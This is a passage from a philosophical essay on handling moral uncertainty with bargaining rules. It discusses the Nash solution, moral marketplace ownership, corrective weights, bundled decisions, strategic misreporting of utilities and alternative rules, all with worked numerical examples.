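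where d is the disagreement point. The first fraction compares what the probable theory loses by conceding with what it has already gained by avoiding disagreement. It is tiny when disagreement would be a disaster on that theory. The second fraction equals 1 when the improbable theory ranks disagreement level with the ordinary project, and is larger when it ranks disagreement lower.

Suppose the probable theory assigns a utility of 1 to the ordinary project, 0 to the insect project and −D to disagreement, while the other theory assigns 1 to the insect project and 0 to both the ordinary project and disagreement. With 1% credence in insect sentience, the probability of choosing the insect project is 1% × (1 + D), up to a maximum of 100%. This probability is 1% if D is 0, 51% if D is 50, and 100% once D reaches 99.

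Caution makes this kind of defeat more likely. Suppose the probable theory's cause would have 2 units of resources under the ordinary project, 1 under the insect project, and 0.01 under disagreement. If that theory's utility is linear, D is 0.99 and the insect project gets a 2% chance. If its utility is −1/x, moving from 1 unit to 2 raises utility by only 0.5, whereas falling from 1 unit to 0.01 lowers it by 99. D is then 198, and the theory with 1% credence wins outright. The more cautious a theory is, the more its subagent will concede to avoid a disastrous disagreement point, even when disagreement is only a device in the calculation.

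An improbable theory can also get close to its favourite option if it ranks disagreement well above the probable theory's favourite, because this rules out the options nearest that favourite. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether real cases meet these conditions, because that depends on how one picks the disagreement point. At the very least, a donor who uses the Nash rule to avoid fanaticism shouldn't choose a catastrophic disagreement point.

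### Owning a share of the budget

In their Moral Marketplace Theory, Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a representative for each moral theory. Each representative owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory, and can spend it on anything the decision-maker could. Representatives may make contracts with each other, but each will sign only if the contract is better on their theory than acting alone. The disagreement point is the outcome when they all spend their own shares as they think best.

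In the first case, Torn Up, Jane is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that recommends deworming pills for distant children and one that recommends local soup kitchens. Neither theory's representative has anything to offer the other, so they make no contract and each spends their own share. If Jane has 60% credence in the first theory, 60% of her money goes to deworming.

Trade matters in Procreation, the earlier case in which Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism. If the utilitarian representative funds fertility and the anti-natalist funds contraception, both theories score 0. If both fund malaria nets, both score 3. But if the anti-natalist funds nets while the utilitarian funds fertility, total utilitarianism scores 6.5 and anti-natalism scores −3.5. Whatever the other does, each representative does better by their own standards by funding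 fertility or contraception instead of nets, but if both do so, they waste the money. Derek Parfit called this an "Each-We Dilemma", and a binding contract to fund nets solves it.

Unequal credences change the contract. With 80% credence in total utilitarianism, the two representatives acting alone produce scores of 6 for the utilitarian and −6 for the other. The utilitarian would now refuse to put everything into nets, because that would score only 3 for them. With the same linear figures, the Nash solution gives 56% of the money to fertility, 44% to nets and nothing to contraception.

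*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022), an earlier sketch of the marketplace idea, suggests that a theory with £1,000 might prefer to act alone if its opponent has only £1. That may be right if the compromise is all-or-nothing. But if money is divisible and returns are linear, both theories can still gain by each moving £1 to the malaria charity, since those two pounds would otherwise have cancelled out.

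Credence determines how much each theory owns, but it isn't used as an exponent, because Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted Nash product. They consider the difference unimportant for their purposes, but using the unweighted product brings back part of the problem about counting theories. If two linear theories own 0.5 each and can make 1.5 in total by cooperating, each gets 0.75. But if one of them enters as two identical theories that own 0.25 each, their shared cause gets 0.83. Using credences as exponents on the gains from trade would remove this effect.

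Lloyd's earlier property rights theory has the same starting point and extends ownership to working time. In his example, Kathleen has to choose a career and where to donate. Climate research matters most on one of her moral theories, and donations to global health matter most on the other. The health representative can therefore trade some of her working hours for money from the climate representative. Kathleen ends up doing more climate research than she would if her hours were simply divided, and she gives all her spare money to global health.

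Lloyd argues for using property rights on the grounds that moral uncertainty is partly a problem of scarcity. A surgeon might wonder whether to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, but if she had plenty of organs, utilitarianism and deontology would agree that she should not. Markets deal with scarcity by giving people initial entitlements and letting them trade. This supports ownership in general, but it doesn't show that credence should determine the initial shares. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that their theory assumes proportional division as the default, so citing the 60/40 result as independent evidence that 60/40 is right would be circular.

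*Metanormative Methods*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, also calls it somewhat odd to model a single person as if beliefs in which she has little credence could independently control her actions, especially when those beliefs work against each other. Ownership more literally describes a charity or a movement whose members control parts of a budget. For an individual, it could still express respect for each view she takes seriously.

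Once each moral view owns a share of the resources, the choice of bargaining formula may matter little. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users choose a set of moral views and several ways of combining them. Rethink Priorities used it to model the effective altruism movement, based on a 2019 survey, and to allocate money among nine projects in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. The moral marketplace and Nash bargaining, both with budget shares set by credence, behaved very similarly and spread the money more widely than any other method. We should expect this when most views have a project that suits them and so have little reason to trade.

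### How much of the disadvantage remains

In Torn Up, ownership completely protects a cautious theory, because there is nothing to bargain over. To test the protection, we need a case with gains from trade. Suppose a square-root theory and a linear theory each own 0.5, and by pooling their resources they can make 1.5 and divide it as they like. If x is the square-root theory's portion, the Nash rule maximises

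(√x − √0.5) × (1 − x)

where 1 − x is the linear theory's gain, 1.5 − x − 0.5. The solution is x ≈ 0.738, compared with 0.75 for a linear theory in the same position. Without ownership, and with both disagreement utilities at zero, the square-root theory would get 0.5, exactly what it could have had with no cooperation at all. Ownership therefore cuts the cost of caution from 0.25 to about 0.012.

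The protection weakens as trade becomes more productive, because ownership secures only the original 0.5.

| Total after pooling | Linear theory's portion | Square-root theory's portion, with ownership | Square-root theory's portion, without ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 4.12 | 3.33 |

When pooling multiplies the resources tenfold, the cautious theory gets 41% of the total, about halfway between the 50% a linear theory would get and the third the cautious theory would get without ownership. Gains that large may be rare in ordinary giving, but they could arise when two theories would otherwise spend most of their resources undoing each other's work.

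Lloyd's own version removes even this remainder, because he doesn't use the Nash rule to divide the gains. He tentatively adopts a rule he calls Position Maximin, which considers only settlements that are Pareto optimal and at least as good as disagreement on every theory. Each theory scores each of these settlements by the fraction of the others that it ranks no higher, and the rule chooses the settlement whose lowest score is highest. When the total is 1.5, the square-root theory's portion can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The rule picks the midpoint, 0.75, because it uses only the order in which the theories rank the settlements. Lloyd values this partly because it lets the rule include theories that don't obey expected utility theory.

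A drawback is that the result now depends on how we measure resources. To say that half of the settlements lie below 0.75, we have to count equal amounts of money as equal ranges of settlements. Lloyd accepts this and assumes, for example, that hours are a better measure of time than squared or logarithmic hours. Such an assumption seems harmless for money, but it is less clear what the right measure would be for a contract about how strictly to protect a river.

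### Owners with nothing to gain

Ownership works less well when a theory already has enough. The housing theory from earlier needs only 30% of the budget but would own 50%. No contract can make it better off, so its gain is zero in every settlement, and so is the Nash product. The formula therefore ranks all settlements equally and doesn't determine how to use the spare 20%.

Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that either use of an indifferent theory's money is appropriate. This answer comes from the earlier case of George and his dream car, in which the demanding theory is Peter Singer's utilitarianism. Expected choiceworthiness tends to require George to give everything, since giving is certain to be permissible and keeping the money might be gravely wrong. Under the marketplace theory, he must give only the share that Singer's view owns. Plant likewise thinks that someone with 10% credence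 in Singer's view should give about 10%, or perhaps a bit more.

This result is attractive for George, but it violates Pareto optimality, one of Nash's conditions, which Kaczmarek and colleagues list among the reasons for using his solution. Giving away the rest of his money too would be better on Singer's view and no worse on the common-sense view. One could defend the exception by saying that the car matters to George, even if the common-sense view is morally indifferent. Nobody has a comparable interest in unused houses. An owner's indifference can therefore mean either that morality leaves a person free to choose or that the money has no further use, and the marketplace theory treats the two alike.

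Position Maximin has a different problem with satiable theories. Suppose a theory owns 0.5, would be fully satisfied with 0.55, and can pool its resources with a linear rival to make 1.5. Giving it more than 0.55 would waste money, so its portion can range only from 0.5 to 0.55, and the rule picks the midpoint, 0.525. The rival gets 0.975, and could fully satisfy the other theory by giving up only 0.025. The Nash rule would give the satiable theory the full 0.55. Lloyd's rule ignores how much each theory gains, which protects a merely cautious theory but can leave a satiable one slightly short.

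Under the Nash rule, ownership gives generous shares to theories that are already close to satisfied. A component with utility 1 − e^(−10x) reaches 99% of its maximum with 0.5 units of resources. If it owns that much and can pool with a linear rival to make 1.5, it ends up with 0.65. Without ownership it would get 0.26, which is enough for about 93% of its maximum. Judged by each theory's own standards, the extra 0.39 would do far more for the rival than it does for this component. If the utility function represents diminishing value, ownership protects resources that the component hardly needs. If it represents caution alone, that objection loses its force, and ownership does what Lloyd wants.

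### Choices that cannot be divided

Many moral decisions involve no budget to divide. In a version of the trolley problem that Kaczmarek and colleagues use, a bystander can save two strangers by pushing a man called George in front of a runaway trolley. The bystander has 10% credence in a theory that requires the push and 90% in one that forbids it, but the push can't be divided in proportion to those credences.

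Treating the available materials as the resource to be divided can do more harm than good. In the Mining Safari case, one flooding shaft contains giraffes and another canaries, and there isn't enough time to block both shafts fully with bricks. Singer's view, which gives the animals equal status, favours saving the canaries, whereas Shelly Kagan's, which gives giraffes higher status, favours saving the giraffes. If the bricks were divided equally, debris would wash into both shafts and kill every animal, which is the worst outcome on both views.

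Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore give each representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of deciding equal to the credence in their theory, and let them sign contracts before the draw. The disagreement point is again the random dictator point. In Mining Safari, saving the canaries scores 20 on Singer's view and 5 on Kagan's, and saving the giraffes scores 10 on both. With equal credences, the lottery has an expected score of 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft lets some of both species survive and scores 16 and 8, so both representatives prefer it to the lottery and agree to it.

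In the trolley case there is no contract to sign, and a 10% chance remains that the bystander pushes George. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The paper's alternative is to run the same model but then do whatever it makes most probable, so that the bystander doesn't push. This removes the randomness, but when the representatives can't agree, a theory with 49% credence may have no influence on what happens.

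Ownership protected the square-root health theory because what it owned was certain, but lottery tickets also bring back the disadvantage of caution. A dam's height can't be divided between two theories for each to use as it likes, so with equal credences each gets an equal chance of deciding the height. To avoid that gamble, the cautious conservation theory accepts a dam at 61% of full height, whereas a linear one would negotiate it down to 50%.

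Lloyd's partial answer for resources that come in a few indivisible units is to hold a separate lottery for each unit, whereas the random dictator point uses one lottery for everything. This helps cautious theories considerably. For the square-root theory with 60% credence, a single lottery over the whole budget is as good as getting 36% of it for certain. Separate lotteries raise that figure to 49% if the budget comes in two equal units and 59% if it comes in ten. They don't help with a single dam or a single push, where there is only one lottery to hold.

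Plant considers a diner who slightly prefers meat, with 40% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% credence that it is fine. Choosing meat with 60% probability seems wrong to Plant because it ignores how much more the choice matters on the theory that condemns meat. Letting the more credible theory overpower the other has the same fault. Plant suggests that the theory that permits meat should instead concede the choice of dinner in return for something later, such as more charity work, since each theory also has a claim on the diner's future money and time. This works only if the bargain covers more than one decision.

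## Changing the weights, the utility scale or the range of decisions

Until the discussion of pooled decisions, "cautious" means having concave utility. Ownership helps a cautious theory by improving its outcome if there is no agreement. The donor could instead keep the anti-utopia point and adjust another part of the Nash product, such as the weights. In her original case, square-root utility makes 60% credence in the health theory count like 43%, so she might give the theory a weight above its credence to compensate.

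### Raising the weight

Suppose one component has utility x^a, its rival is linear, and both have a disagreement utility of zero. If the first component has weight w, its share of the budget is wa/(wa + 1 − w). To give it a share equal to its credence p, the donor sets this expression equal to p and solves for the weight:

w = p / (p + a(1 − p))

With equal credences and square-root utility, the weight is 2/3. The table gives some other values, calculated for illustration.

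| Exponent a | Weight needed at 50% credence | Weight needed at 60% credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

With more components, the donor divides each credence by the component's exponent and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the credences are 40%, 30% and 30%, and only the first component has square-root utility, the weights are about 57%, 21% and 21%. The budget is then split 40/30/30 again.

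A utility function with a ceiling needs a much larger correction. For 1 − e^(−10x), half the budget secures 99% of the maximum and the next dollar adds almost nothing, so keeping half the money there takes a weight of about 0.97. The weight also depends on the size of the budget. A weight of 0.56 would be enough if the budget were a tenth as large, but the rival's weight would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ if it were ten times as large.

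The correction can fail completely when the disagreement point is the random dictator lottery. The donor's linear future-generations theory values that lottery the same as a sure 40% of the budget, so it gains nothing over the lottery from a 60/40 split, and no weight below 1 makes the Nash rule choose that split.

A bigger problem is that the donor has other decisions to make. Suppose she has to choose between two policies she can combine only by drawing lots. Curvature makes no difference here, and with the anti-utopia point, the chance of each theory's policy being chosen equals the theory's weight. If she keeps the weight of 0.97, a theory with 50% credence gets its policy 97% of the time. A theory with 10% credence and an exponent of 0.1 needs a weight of 0.53 to get a tenth of the budget. With that weight, it would get its policy more than half the time in such choices, even against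 a rival with 90% credence.

She could use a different weight for each decision, but she can calculate the weight only if she already knows what share the theory ought to get, in which case she learns nothing from the Nash rule.

Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proves that the weighted Nash solutions are exactly those that arise when we replicate the bargainers and apply Nash's symmetric rule to the enlarged group. One way to understand the weights, then, is as a ratio of copies. As before, 60/40 credences give three copies of the health theory and two of its rival. The corrective weight of 0.75 gives three copies against one, as if the donor had ruled out one of the two possibilities on the rival's side, although she has learned nothing against it. A weight of 0.97 gives roughly thirty copies against one.

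Another reading makes it even clearer what she would give up. In *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, Anbarci and Sun (2012) consider a lottery that gives each bargainer its best outcome with probability equal to its weight, and its disagreement utility otherwise. The weighted Nash solution always gives each bargainer at least the expected utility of this lottery. They prove that the solution with those weights is the only one that meets both this guarantee and Nash's condition about removing losing options.

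Without the symmetry condition, Nash's other conditions don't determine the weights. A useful argument for setting them equal to credences is that a theory with 60% credence is then guaranteed at least 60% of its largest possible gain in every decision. With a corrective weight of 0.97, the cautious theory is guaranteed at least 97% of its largest possible gain and its rival at least 3%, even if the donor finds them equally credible.

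### Measuring utility in money

The donor could also remove the curve instead of compensating for it. Under each theory, she could measure an option's value by the amount of money for that theory's cause that would be equally good. A sure 60% of the budget for global health then counts as 0.6 whether the health theory's utility is linear or a square root, and the Nash rule again gives a 60/40 split.

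A theory's ranking of riskless outcomes does not rule this out. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, many different scales represent such a ranking equally well. They use the scale based on gambles, which they consider arguably the most natural. Their reason becomes clear when some options are gambles, because the donor then has to decide how to convert a gamble into money.

One way is to take the average amount. Suppose she has one indivisible grant and equal credence in the square-root health theory and the linear future-generations theory. She can give the grant to either cause, toss a coin between them, or fund a compromise project. The compromise is as good as 45% of the grant according to the health theory, and 51% according to the future-generations theory.

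The coin toss gives each cause half of the grant on average, for a product of 0.25. The compromise has a product of 0.45 × 0.51, or about 0.23, so the rule selects the coin toss. But the health theory values the coin toss only as much as a sure 25% of the grant, and the future-generations theory values it as much as a sure 50%. Both theories therefore rank the compromise higher, and the donor has no moral reason to prefer the coin toss. The ordinary Nash rule, which uses the theories' actual utilities, selects the compromise.

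She can avoid this mistake by using the certainty equivalent of each gamble instead of the average. The coin toss then counts as 0.25 and 0.5, with a product of 0.125, so she chooses the compromise. This version never selects an option that every theory ranks below some available alternative, because a theory's certainty equivalent rises whenever its expected utility does.

With power utilities, however, using certainty equivalents is the same as using corrective weights. If an option has expected utility U on a theory with exponent a, its certainty equivalent is U^(1/a). Raising that to the power of the credence p gives U^(p/a), so the theory's weight in effect rises from p to p/a. The square-root theory again counts twice as much as an equally credible linear theory, and in a choice between two policies, its preferred policy is chosen two thirds of the time.

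The results are more moderate when utility has a ceiling. The component with utility 1 − e^(−10x) gets half of a sure budget. If it then faces a choice between two policies, each worth the whole budget on one theory and nothing on the other, its preferred policy has a 63% chance of being chosen, compared with 97% under a fixed corrective weight.

Certainty equivalents are clearly the better of the two conversions, but they require a resource that every theory values and that can match every option. Under a theory that forbids killing, there may be no amount of money for the homeless that is as important as not killing someone. Certainty equivalents also remove curvature whether it represents caution or diminishing value, and removing it is easy to defend only when it represents caution.

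### Bargaining over chances

Both corrections distort choices between two policies, where the ordinary Nash rule already gives each theory a chance equal to its credence. The donor might therefore try to make the budget more like such a choice by having the theories bargain over the probability of controlling all of the money, instead of over shares of it.

If we scale each theory's utility to run from 0 to 1, a lottery that gives one theory control of the budget with probability q has a utility of q on that theory and 1 − q on the other. So the frontier of possible agreements is a straight line, whatever the shape of the utility functions. With the anti-utopia point as the disagreement point, the Nash rule selects the lottery whose chances equal the credences, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove for any choice between two options.

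Equally credible square-root and linear components would each have a 50% chance of getting all the money, for an expected utility of 0.5. The ordinary Nash division gives them utilities of 0.58 and 0.67 respectively, so both are better off under it, including the cautious component that the change was supposed to help. The change raises the cautious component's average share from a third of the money to half, but a 50% chance of getting everything has the same utility for that component as a guaranteed quarter.

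This always happens with a budget because of the guarantee that Anbarci and Sun describe. The lottery over control gives each theory exactly the guaranteed minimum, so the ordinary split can't be worse for either. If the donor let the theories renegotiate before the draw, with the lottery as their random dictator point, they would agree on a sure division. With equal credences, the square-root component would get 37% of the money, which is more than a third but well short of half.

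The rule also ranks lotteries oddly. Suppose two theories are equally credible and directly opposed. Each theory's favourite option has a Nash product of zero, so the rule ranks the two options equally, but it ranks a coin toss between them above both. Under expected utility theory, a gamble between two equally good options is exactly as good as either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't treat this violation as an objection in itself, because any rule that genuinely differs from maximising expected choiceworthiness must break one of the axioms of expected utility theory.

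### Settling many decisions together

Tossing a coin for each decision also ignores how much each decision matters to each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show why this can be a problem with the example of Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two others die, and she can give $1 million either to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction.

Jenny has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense moral theory. According to total utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than helping the homeless. According to the common-sense theory, killing is much worse than letting die, and helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk.

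If Jenny makes each choice separately, she should toss a fair coin twice under the Nash rule. If she treats them as one choice among four combinations, the rule selects a single combination. The utilities in the table come from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt. The last column shows the product of the two theories' gains over the anti-utopia point, which has a utility of −10 on both theories.

| Jenny's choice | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense theory | Product of gains |
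|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 | 361 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 | 1 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Two separate coin tosses | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Under the Nash rule, Jenny lets the two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk. Each theory gets its preferred option in the choice where it has 19 points at stake, and loses only 1 point in the other. The result is the same for any credence in total utilitarianism between 5% and 95%.

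The Nash rule can be applied without knowing whether a point on one theory equals a point on the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish two senses in which the stakes can be higher on one theory. In the first, the difference between the options is larger on a scale that both theories share. In the second, the choice is more important relative to a typical choice on the same theory. The Nash rule can respond to stakes in the second sense, but only if the bargain includes enough options to reveal them.

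Settling many decisions together can greatly benefit a cautious component, meaning one that gives priority to avoiding harm. Suppose a decision-maker faces ten choices, one of them dangerous, and two equally weighted components disagree about all ten. For the cautious component, getting its way is worth 91 points on the dangerous choice and 1 point on each of the others. For its rival, getting its way is worth 10 points on every choice. If the decision-maker tosses a coin for each choice, each component gets 50 points on average. If she settles the ten together, the cautious component decides the dangerous choice and gets 91 points, while its rival decides the other nine and gets 90.

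In the example, the cautious component gets its way on the dangerous choice, and on nothing else, at any weight from 10% to 91%. Even with a weight of 1%, it gets its way on that choice 10% of the time.

The improvement is even greater when there are several dangers, because a decision-maker who tosses a coin for each of five dangerous choices avoids all five only about 3% of the time.

Pooling doesn't solve the problem of curvature, though. If a donor divides ten equal budgets together, and the square-root theory's total utility is the sum of the square roots of the amounts it gets from each, it still gets a third of each budget. Pooling could even leave a cautious theory with less money, because it may give up money in return for control of a dangerous decision. It would be better off by its own standards, even though it would seem to have lost influence if you looked only at the budget.

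### The problem of small worlds

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count Jenny's case against the Nash rule, because the rule's advice depends on whether she considers her choices together or separately. They call this a problem of small worlds, after a similar problem in decision theory. The most fundamental description of her situation would cover every choice she will ever face, but in practice she has to consider a smaller set, and there are many ways to pick one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think a usable rule should give much the same advice for a wide variety of these sets, and the Nash rule does not.

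Maximising expected choiceworthiness has no direct counterpart to this problem, as long as the theories agree that the choices are separate. If we treat the points in Jenny's table as comparable, letting the two die is 19 points better on one theory and 1 point worse on the other. Reducing extinction risk has the same scores with the theories reversed. Adding up the points therefore favours both actions, whether Jenny considers them together or separately.

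This advantage depends on a common scale, which the Nash rule was meant to do without. One version of expected choiceworthiness, designed for incomparable theories, first rescales each theory's utilities. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that this version has its own problem of small worlds, a point they credit to an unpublished manuscript by Lloyd.

Kaczmarek and colleagues also deny that the choice of how much to include must be arbitrary. A rule for moral uncertainty is supposed to help someone decide what to do, so they propose that her options are the plans of action she can decide on at the time, a view they call decisionism. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the donation together, so she should bargain over all four combinations. She can't decide now on a plan for every situation in the rest of her life, so she doesn't have to bargain over that.

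This gives the right answer for Jenny and is a reasonable way to set the range of decisions. But Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open exactly what it takes to be able to decide on something, and they are only cautiously optimistic about the approach. It also lacks the consistency that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt asked for. Under it, two people with the same credences and the same choices ahead should act differently if one can plan further ahead, and nothing ensures that the shorter plan approximates the longer one.

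The difficulty is serious for a harm-avoiding component because dangerous choices may be rare and lie in the future. Suppose the decision-maker in the earlier example will face the nine ordinary choices but might never face the dangerous one. If the chance is 10%, the cautious component still concedes all nine ordinary choices in return for control of the dangerous one. If the chance is 5%, it also gets its way on about a quarter of the ordinary choices, and if the chance is 1%, on about 45% of them. Her everyday decisions therefore depend on how likely she thinks a future danger is, which may be very hard to estimate.

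For pooling to protect a cautious component, the decision-maker must also be able to remember what the component gave up and be willing to honour the bargain later. Suppose the nine ordinary choices come first and the rival determines all of them. If the decision-maker then treats the dangerous choice as a new problem and tosses a coin, the cautious component averages 45.5 points, less than the 50 it would have averaged from ten separate coin tosses.

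### Misreported utilities

So far, the donor has known each theory's utility function. But someone has to write that function down, and a foundation, for instance, might ask the staff who favour each theory to do it. Those staff may have an interest in misstating the theory's attitude to risk.

Economists have studied this problem for ordinary bargainers. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) considers two parties who divide a single good after reporting their utility functions. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) summarises the result, which it also credits to Kannai. If the Nash rule determines the division and the parties may report only concave functions, each does best to report the least concave one, whatever the other reports. With a single good, both therefore claim to be risk-neutral and get equal shares.

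The square-root component's advocate would therefore claim that its utility is linear. This would raise its share from a third to a half, and its true utility from 0.58 to 0.71. The linear component's advocate can't do the same, because its true utility function is already the least concave one allowed. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez 2003) works through a similar case with two goods and concludes that misreporting favours the more cautious side, which has more room to exaggerate.

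If the donor uses credences as weights, the same reasoning leads again to a 60/40 split. Each theory's advocate would claim that the theory is risk-neutral, and the Nash rule would then divide the budget by credence. Lloyd wanted this division, but it arises because the rule no longer receives any information about how the theories rank gambles.

The result also depends on forbidding risk-loving reports. Gómez sees no reason why someone willing to lie about their utility function would stop at risk neutrality. In his version of the game, the parties can report any increasing utility function. If the reports imply that some gamble is better for both parties than a sure division, a coin toss decides who gets everything. This game has many equilibria. In his example, the cautious party can end up with anything from a quarter to a half of the goods, because it values the coin toss the same as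 a sure quarter, while its rival values it the same as a sure half. A party that can commit to a report first has an advantage.

When there are several goods, the parties can also lie about which goods they want most. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, compares the results with those of a market in which both parties have equal incomes and buy what they truly like best. For a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's, he shows that any equilibrium of this market is also an equilibrium outcome of the misreporting game. According to Kıbrıs, with several goods no report is best whatever the other party does. But if both parties report linear utilities in equilibrium, the outcome is always one that this market could produce.

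We can apply this to the ten pooled choices by treating the right to make each choice as a good. If all ten rights have the same price and each component can afford five, the cautious component buys the dangerous choice and four ordinary ones. Its rival, which cares equally about all ten, takes the other five. Compared with honest bargaining, the cautious component's total rises from 91 points to 95, while its rival's falls from 90 to 50. To get this result, the cautious component's advocate would have to pretend that the dangerous choice mattered barely more than the others. So an arrangement that works well when the components' priorities are known can leave one side much worse off when they are not.

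Corrective weights reverse the incentive in simple division. If the donor gives more weight to theories whose advocates report more caution, exaggerating that caution won't increase a theory's share of the budget, because the correction is designed to keep the share equal to the credence. But the extra weight also applies to choices between policies, where it makes the theory's preferred policy more likely to be chosen. The advocate would therefore claim that the theory is extremely cautious.

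Appearing risk-neutral isn't always best under the ordinary rule either. With the indivisible grant, if the health theory's advocate claims that the theory's utility is linear, the donor tosses a coin. An honest report would lead her to fund the compromise, which is better according to the health theory. In the mosquito trial, with refusal as the disagreement point, the advocate of a linear conservation theory could raise the theory's payment from 1.75 to 1.91 by claiming that its utility is logarithmic.

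## Normalised sums and other bargaining rules

Corrective weights and certainty equivalents keep the Nash product and change what goes into it. The donor could instead replace the product with another rule. To see whether this would help a cautious theory, suppose that it divides a budget of 1 with another theory that has equal credence. The cautious theory has square-root utility, the other has linear utility, and each gets zero utility from no money. The Nash rule gives the cautious theory a third of the budget. The figures below are illustrative calculations.

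### Five rules for one budget

A normalised sum rescales each theory's utilities by a measure of their spread, multiplies them by the credence in the theory and adds the results. It is a form of expected choiceworthiness that uses the spread to set the otherwise missing exchange rate between the theories' utilities. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention the range from worst to best and the standard deviation as measures of spread.

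Both theories' utilities already run from 0 to 1, so normalising by range changes nothing. If x is the square-root theory's share, the rule maximises

√x + (1 − x)

Extra money raises the first term at the rate 1/(2√x) and lowers the second at the rate 1. These rates are equal at x = 0.25, so the cautious theory gets 25%, less than under the Nash rule.

The standard deviation depends on which options the donor includes. If she counts every division of the budget equally, it is 0.236 for the square-root theory and 0.289 for the linear one. The square-root theory has the smaller spread because it gives most divisions a fairly high utility. Dividing by a smaller number gives it more weight, and the sum

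√x/0.236 + (1 − x)/0.289

peaks at x = 0.375. Philosophers call this variance normalisation, since theories with equal standard deviations also have equal variances. The 37.5% is not very robust, though. If the donor spaced the options evenly along the square-root theory's utility scale instead of by amounts of money, that theory would get 27%.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that picks the efficient settlement at which each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Here that means √x = 1 − x, so x is about 0.38 and each theory gets about 62% of its largest possible gain.

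The last rule, from Micha Perles and Michael Maschler, picks the halfway point on the path of possible divisions from one theory's favourite to the other's. In each short step along the path, one theory loses some utility and the other gains some, and the step's length is the square root of the product of the loss and the gain. In this case, the length of a step at x is proportional to x^(−1/4), so the distance from x = 0 is proportional to x^(3/4). The halfway point is where x^(3/4) = 1/2, which gives the square-root theory about 40%.

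The table adds two theories from earlier, each facing the same linear rival. One has utility 1 − e^(−10x). The other is the housing theory, whose utility rises linearly until it has 30% of the budget.

| Rule | Square root | 1 − e^(−10x) | Housing theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum normalised by range | 25% | 23% | 30% |
| Nash | 33% | 22% | 30% |
| Sum normalised by variance | 37.5% | 27% | 30% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 38% | 17% | 23% |
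| Perles–Maschler | 40% | 14% | 15% |

No rule gives any of these theories half of the money, and the rules that give the most to the square-root theory give the least to the other two. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule shifts money towards whichever theory is less satisfied under the Nash rule. In the first column this is the square-root theory (58% against 67%), and in the second it is the linear rival (78% against 89%). A sum keeps funding a theory as long as the next dollar adds more rescaled utility there than it would for the rival. The exponential theory gains so much utility from its first dollars that it receives 23% of the budget under a sum, even though it is 90% satisfied by then.

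Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, both theories are equally satisfied, at 77%. For the housing theory, this means that nearly a quarter of the people sleeping rough stay on the street, even though housing them would take another 7% of the budget.

Kalai and Smorodinsky accepted results like this because they replaced Nash's condition about removing losing options with a requirement that a party should not lose when its prospects improve. Suppose housing the first three quarters of the rough sleepers costs 25% of the budget, and housing the rest would take all the remaining money. The Nash rule gives the housing theory 25% and its rival 75%. Then a cheaper method makes it possible to house everyone for 30% of the budget. The rival could now have more money at every level of housing, but the Nash rule cuts its share from 75% to 70%, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule raises it to 77%.

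Whether the rival theory has a complaint depends on whether the donor sees herself as arbitrating between two people or as acting on her own moral uncertainty. Between two people, it would be odd for a discovery that helps both to leave one of them poorer. But a donor with equal credence in the two theories can now finish housing everyone for another 5% of her budget, and it seems reasonable for her to do so.

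### Caution under the other rules

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved that risk aversion is also a disadvantage under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule when the parties divide something riskless. In Rausser and Simon's version of the argument, both utility functions run from 0 to 1, and making a bargainer more risk-averse raises their function everywhere between the ends. That bargainer then reaches any given level of utility in between with less money, so the rule gives them less.

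However, the two rules respond to different kinds of caution. Suppose a theory values each dollar equally up to half of the budget, and half as much after that. Against a linear rival with equal credence, it still gets half of the budget under the Nash rule, but only 43% under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Half of the budget would give it 67% of its possible utility, because it values the second half less, while its rival would get only 50%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule therefore reduces its share until the two percentages are equal. A theory can lose money under this rule because of how it values outcomes that it would not get anyway.

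A similar argument applies to the Perles–Maschler rule when the budget is riskless. Making a theory more risk-averse shrinks its later gains relative to its earlier ones, so the steps near the end of the walk become shorter compared with those near the start, and the halfway point moves towards a smaller share for that theory. For Nash solutions with unequal weights, de Koster credits the corresponding result to Peters and Tijs.

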